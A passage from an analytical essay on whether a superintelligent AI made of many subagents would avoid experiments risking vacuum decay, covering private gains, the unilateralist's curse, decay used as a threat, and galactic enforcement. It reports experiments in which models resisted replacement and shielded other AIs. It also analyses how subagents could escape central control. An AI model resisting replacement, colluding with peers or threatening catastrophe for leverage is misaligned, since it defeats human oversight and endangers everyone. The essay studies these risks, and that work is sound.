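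Castle Bravo is weaker evidence about whether sharing the danger makes people careful, because the worst harm fell on people other than the designers. But it shows that specialists can get the basic physics right, know that a mistake will be harmful, and still leave out the most important process. The designers learned of their error by measuring the explosion, whereas an AI that triggered vacuum decay through a similar omission would be destroyed before it could discover the mistake.

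### Where the comparison with a superintelligence fails

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would probably avoid many of these mistakes. It would be unlikely to mix up units or to confuse an upper limit with an estimate, as the collider reviewers did. It could repeat a long calculation by many different methods and, if it were patient, spend a century checking the result, whereas the Los Alamos physicists had to finish their checks during a war. It might also be less prone than people to finding the answer it hopes for, although training could give it biases of its own.

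Intelligence helps less with errors of theory. Kelvin, for example, needed the discovery of radioactivity more than greater intelligence. Suppose that the theory, model and calculation each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. An AI that removed every error in the model and calculation would reduce the total chance of error only from about three in 1,000 to one in 1,000. It could reduce the remaining chance of error through safe measurements, such as a better value for the top quark's mass, but not by thinking harder about conditions that nobody has observed.

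A superintelligence would also work further from familiar conditions. Cosmic rays have many times produced collisions like those at RHIC and the Large Hadron Collider, so the case for the colliders' safety did not depend on theory alone. An AI that built a cloud of Higgs particles or collided particles at the Planck energy might have to rely only on the theory it was trying to test. It could be better at physics than any human and still be more likely to make a mistake, because it would be answering harder questions.

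It might therefore use a rule that doesn't depend on its favourite theory. It could treat any experiment outside the range of natural events as dangerous until independent arguments showed otherwise, instead of rejecting every theory that forbids decay, as the forum questioner suggested. In the formula, this means not assuming that P(X|¬A) is small just because P(X|A) is. An AI that wanted only to survive would have good reason to adopt this rule if it recognised how fallible its theories were.

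The collider reviews improved because of Kent, who was outside the two groups, had no part in running the experiment, and was free to publish his objections. Ord and colleagues recommend arranging such criticism deliberately, with one team assessing the risk and another trying to demonstrate it. A singleton would have no outsiders, so it would have to create its own critics. Exact copies would tend to share its blind spots, so their agreement would be worth little. Copies that differed enough to notice its mistakes might also have different goals.

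## Subagents and rivals inside one AI system

Copies with different goals are a problem for step 4 of the restraint argument, which assumes that the AI acts as one agent.

An AI able to build accelerators longer than the distance to the Sun would probably have copies, improved successors, specialised systems that run particular laboratories, and perhaps settlements around other stars. Any of these that made its own decisions would be a subagent. Vacuum decay would destroy all of them, unless some had already settled beyond the bubble's reach. But dividing the AI changes who benefits from a risky experiment, how many minds judge its safety, and who can threaten whom.

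### Whether a divided AI is still a singleton

Copies may start out in full agreement and later disagree. Salib argues that even one of the mildest forms of self-improvement, in which an AI only moves to faster hardware, could change its goals, because a much faster mind would solve problems differently and would find it hard to deal with objects in a slow world.

A copy can also compete with its maker despite having the same goal, as when each AI counts only the paper clips it makes itself. Salib thinks that training tends to produce such self-centred goals, because an AI learns a lot from rewards for clips it makes and almost nothing from rewards for clips made by anyone in the world. Two systems could avoid the conflict by sharing a single score, so that neither could gain without the other. This would be hard for settlements light-years apart, which would need to keep their own records.

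Competition could make the drift worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that agents who don't care how their successors' values change save the resources needed to prevent it. If settlements compete to expand, those that use the fewest resources to keep their values fixed may spread fastest.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can contain many agents with separate goals. But it must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence, and a subagent that can trigger vacuum decay is such a threat. An AI that cannot stop its subagents from triggering it is therefore not a singleton, even if it dominates everyone else. Calling an AI a singleton does not show that step 4 is true, because we would have to know that step 4 is true before we could apply the term.

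Distance limits how much an AI can control. Suppose a settlement D light-years from the centre needs T years to build a machine that could trigger decay. News of the work takes D years to reach the centre, and a force sent back at nearly the speed of light takes another D years to arrive. The centre can stop the work only if T is greater than 2D. If the machine takes 50 years to build, the centre can stop only settlements within 25 light-years, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. An AI could therefore be a singleton in its own neighbourhood but not in its galaxy.

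The AI could station enforcers closer to the settlements, but it would need millions of them to cover the Milky Way. Each would have to be strong enough to overpower a settlement and free to act without waiting for orders, so the enforcers would also be subagents, and more dangerous than the settlements they watched.

### Private gains

Suppose an AI's resources are worth V in total and an experiment would add G to them if it did not trigger decay. The AI consists of n subagents with equal shares, each of which cares only about its own share, and whichever one runs the experiment keeps the whole gain. That subagent is choosing between a certain V/n and a chance of 1 − p of having V/n + G, where p is the probability of decay. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it goes ahead when

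p < G/(G + V/n)

With n = 1, this is the limit for an undivided AI. As the number of subagents grows, each one has less to lose, while the prize stays the same size. The table assumes that G is 1% of V.

| Number of subagents | Highest acceptable risk if one subagent keeps the gain | Highest acceptable risk if all share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.99% |
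| 1,000 | 91% | 0.99% |

For example, suppose there are 100 subagents and the experiment has a 30% risk of decay. The subagent that runs it holds 1% of V now and would hold 2% after a success, so its expected holding rises to 1.4% and it goes ahead. The other 99 have no say in the decision, and their combined expected holdings fall from 99% of V to 69.3%.

Dividing an AI also undoes the caution that comes from being nearly satisfied. The AI with the flattening utility curve and resources of R = 10 would accept a risk of only about one in 230,000 to gain 1% more. If it splits into 100 subagents, each with R = 0.1 and the same curve applied to its own share, the same gain would double one subagent's resources, and each subagent would accept a 47.5% risk to get it.

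The subagents can all understand this and still be unable to avoid it. Suppose each of the 100 has an experiment with a 10% risk of destroying everything and a gain of 1% of V. Running it doubles a subagent's resources nine times out of ten, so it raises that subagent's expected resources by 80% whatever the others do. If all 100 run their experiments, the chance that anything survives is about one in 38,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each subagent does better by running its experiment even though all would be far better off if none did.

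Economists say that an actor with a stake in the whole of something has an encompassing interest in it, because damage to the whole is damage to what the actor owns. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this idea, among other arguments, to a misaligned superintelligence that wants to acquire things, and finds that under surprisingly weak conditions it would refrain from taking everything from humans. An undivided AI has an encompassing interest in the universe's survival, but a subagent with a thousandth of the AI's resources has very little of that interest, even though vacuum decay would destroy it just as completely.

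Equal sharing removes the effect entirely. If each subagent receives G/n, then n cancels out of the gain and the loss, and the risk limit is G/(G + V). Partial sharing helps less than one might expect. If there are 100 subagents and the one that ran the experiment has to give up half of its gain, it still accepts a risk of up to 33%. If it has to give up 95%, it accepts up to 4.8%, almost five times the limit for the whole system. Knowledge is fairly easy to pool, because a subagent can send a discovery to all the others and still have it. Energy released in one place is harder to distribute, and a subagent that expected to lose its gain might hide it.

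The companies that build AI are a human example of this problem. In May 2023 the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable systems, even though the developers would die in such a catastrophe along with everyone else. The company that succeeded first would keep much of the profit, and Salib wrote a year later that a main justification American firms gave was that competitors in China would continue even if they stopped. The comparison isn't exact, since the signatories may have thought the risk was small or that their own systems would be safer than a rival's.

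### Independent errors

Subagents that share every gain and want exactly the same thing could still destroy one another by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants what is best for the group but makes random errors in estimating whether the action is good. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if even one member overrates it enough.

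If each of N members has a probability p of making this mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one makes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each subagent has a 1% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe.

| Number of subagents | Chance that at least one judges the experiment safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The members in this model are neither selfish nor biased towards action, and the average of their estimates would be close to the truth, but the most optimistic member decides. A similar problem occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

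Bostrom and colleagues give several cases from history. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat's case combines an error with a rivalry, because his estimate of what a rival would do changed his mind.

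A member of such a group can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It should ask what the action is worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. In the paper's example, the true values of possible actions are spread around zero, and the errors are about as large as that spread. If the spread is one unit, a member of a pair should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. To set the right threshold, a member has to know roughly how many others could act, and a distant settlement might not know how many new agents able to act had appeared since its last news.

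Subagents could also agree on who decides. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas consider a rule under which only the tallest member of a group may act. The rule is arbitrary, but in a group of five it does nearly as well as more complicated thresholds, because it leaves one chance of error instead of five. However, nobody checks the tallest member. The philosophers prefer that members defer to existing laws and institutions, on the principle "comply in action, defy in thought".

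An AI could go further and require several subagents to approve each experiment. If five of the 100 have to judge it safe, the chance that a dangerous experiment goes ahead falls from 63% to about 0.3%. Requiring all 100 to approve would almost eliminate that danger, but a single mistaken refusal would then block a safe experiment. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, though a patient AI would lose little if a safe experiment were blocked.

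These figures assume that the errors are independent. Exact copies share blind spots, so they would mostly go wrong together. The chance that at least one of 100 copies went wrong would then be close to 1% instead of 63%, but the vote would fail in those cases because all 100 would approve.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters much in ordinary life. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it seems very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries negotiate over such matters and share their estimates in the process. Likewise, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later tests look for them.

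Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where society has no such safeguards, as with rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three categories. A machine that might trigger vacuum decay would also belong to all three, and no later test could catch the error. Rare disasters also leave so little data that people have to rely on models, so their estimates differ widely and the most optimistic one is more extreme. The experts surveyed on whether technology could trigger decay were divided in this way.

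### Decay as a threat

A subagent might want the ability to trigger decay without meaning to use it. *Vacuum Decay*, an online summary of the expert survey, suggests that someone might develop the technology for defence or "as a threat to gain supremacy". It compares this with Project Sundial, the physicist Edward Teller's proposal for a hydrogen bomb far larger than any ever built.

Suppose one of 100 equal subagents demands a tenth of all the AI's resources and threatens to trigger vacuum decay if the others refuse. The other 99 would lose everything, so they do better to give in if they think the chance of it carrying out the threat is above about 10%. If it demanded only a thousandth of the total, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough, so the threat can work even when the others think it is very unlikely to be carried out.

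The subagent making the demand also takes a risk, since the threat may end in decay. The calculation is the same as for the private gain, with the sum demanded in place of G. To gain a tenth of V, the subagent would accept up to a 91% chance of decay.

However, a subagent that wants to survive has trouble making a threat to trigger vacuum decay believable. The others know that it would back down if they refused, because triggering decay would then destroy it and gain it nothing. It could solve this by building a machine that triggers decay automatically if the others refuse. An agent that does not mind decay needs no such machine. For instance, the others have less reason to expect an agent to back down if it has finished the only thing it wanted to do. Self-preservation is therefore a disadvantage when subagents threaten each other, and an AI that contains many subagents may give more and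 more of its resources to the ones that care least about surviving.

The other subagents could protect themselves by committing never to give in to threats. If the commitment is firm and everyone knows about it, a subagent that wants resources has no reason to make a threat. But every subagent that might be threatened has to keep the commitment. If one gives in, others learn that threats work. And if a threatening subagent wrongly believes that its victims will give in, its automatic machine destroys them all.

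A subagent may also build a trigger only because it fears that another has one. Salib makes a similar point about the race to build AI, which may be a stag hunt, a game in which each player is content to hold back as long as the others do. The game has two stable outcomes, one where everyone builds and one where no one does. Holding back is easier to maintain in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but it still requires each subagent to be confident that all the others will hold back.

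### Many settlements over a long time

Jordan Stone, who led the expert survey, combines these dangers into a general argument in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Settlements in different star systems are too far apart to govern one another, and each eventually becomes powerful enough to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Whatever the motive, even a small constant chance of such a disaster makes one nearly certain given enough settlements and time.

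Suppose a galaxy has 100 million independent settlements, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering decay. The chance that at least one triggers it is about 10% in the first century, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.995% over 10,000 years. *Destroying the universe* concludes that if decay is possible and someone can trigger it, leaving space settlement unregulated would be unwise, because a single advanced civilisation could trigger it alone.

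The conclusion depends on the chance staying above some fixed level. If the risk from all the settlements together were 1% in the first 1,000 years and halved every 1,000 years after that, the total over all time would stay below 2%. Stone allows for this when he suggests that humanity's descendants might become so wise that none would ever cause such a disaster.

Otherwise, Stone thinks a galaxy would need a system of government that spread at least as fast as the settlers and that nobody could overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every way of causing the disaster, observe any activity that might lead to it, and have the power to stop it. It would also have to find any emerging alien civilisations and bring them into the system. Stone comments that the requirements for knowledge and power basically describe God. To cope with slow communication, he suggests a network of superintelligences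 that act independently but coordinate with one another, so his solution also has to deal with subagents.

In a February 2026 follow-up, he grouped remedies by what makes the settlements dangerous: their power, their differing values, and their number. Changing any one of these would reduce the danger.

| What to change | How | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Limit each settlement to fewer resources than a trigger needs, with a stronger enforcer or a league of neighbours to uphold the limit | Settlements combine their resources, or the enforcer causes the disaster |
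| Differences in values | Send the same AI to every star and update all the copies from one centre | The centre fails or becomes corrupt, or every copy makes the same mistake |
| Numbers | Collect distant resources with machines that cannot decide anything for themselves, and let people expand into simulated worlds instead | The machines have to stay obedient for as long as they run |

Stone does not choose between them. He worries that a powerful enforcer monitoring everyone's communications would threaten their freedom, but a misaligned AI probably would not share that worry. Resource limits would work best if a trigger needs far more than one star system can supply, as *Destroying the universe* predicts. They would work much less well if Strumia's electron streams prove practical, since those would need a project only about the size of a solar system.

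Stone regards converging values as one of the strongest reasons not to be alarmed. Advanced civilisations might all discover the same moral truths, or similar incentives and AI designs might lead them to similar conclusions. They would only need to agree not to risk destroying the universe. An AI could start with shared values by copying its own goals into every settlement.

Subagents with the same goal would still gamble with one another's survival if each wanted paper clips of its own. Converging values remove that problem only if each subagent values what the others have as much as what it has. Even then, the unilateralist's curse remains, because Bostrom and colleagues' model already assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

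### Cooperation and control

Salib argues that AIs could cooperate better than humans do, partly because an exact copy can predict what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself. This changes the decision for the 100 subagents with their 10% experiments. A subagent that expects all the others to choose as it does compares 1% of V for certain if they all refrain with a one-in-38,000 chance of 2% if they all experiment, so it refrains.

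The reasoning works only while the copies are alike and face the same choice. A settlement that has changed over 10,000 years, or found an opportunity no other settlement has, cannot assume that the rest will decide as it does. AIs could instead show one another their code, but Salib notes that they would have to understand it, which may be hard. He also accepts that cooperation might break down as the number of AIs grows, and an AI spread across a galaxy would have an enormous number of subagents.

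The experiments on self-preservation and peer preservation offer only limited evidence about how an AI treats related AIs. Qwen3-30B resisted replacement less when its replacement was a version of itself, and several models protected other AIs, but neither experiment gave a model the chance to benefit itself at the expense of all its copies. Protective behaviour could also be harmful in a divided AI, because subagents that covered for one another would make it harder for the rest to learn of a dangerous experiment.

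Carlsmith separates the conflicts that agreement can solve from those it can't. If a race would leave every participant worse off, all of them have a reason to stop it, and better technology may help them make binding promises. Most conflicts over dangerous experiments would be of this kind. But no one can bargain with an agent that values the destructive behaviour itself, such as Carlsmith's example of a locust-like agent that wants only to burn through resources as fast as possible. Other subagents would be equally unable to bargain with one whose values had drifted until it wanted to end all suffering by ending the universe, so they would have to stop it by force.

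The size of the machines would make this easier. Nobody could secretly build an accelerator several times longer than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the work would probably take decades, so a ruler within a few light-years would have time to notice and intervene. But watching for construction would not be enough once the AI had such machines for its own research. Strumia's simulation suggests that a subagent in charge of a permitted experiment could trigger decay by turning up the source by about a ninth, and the others would then have no time to respond.
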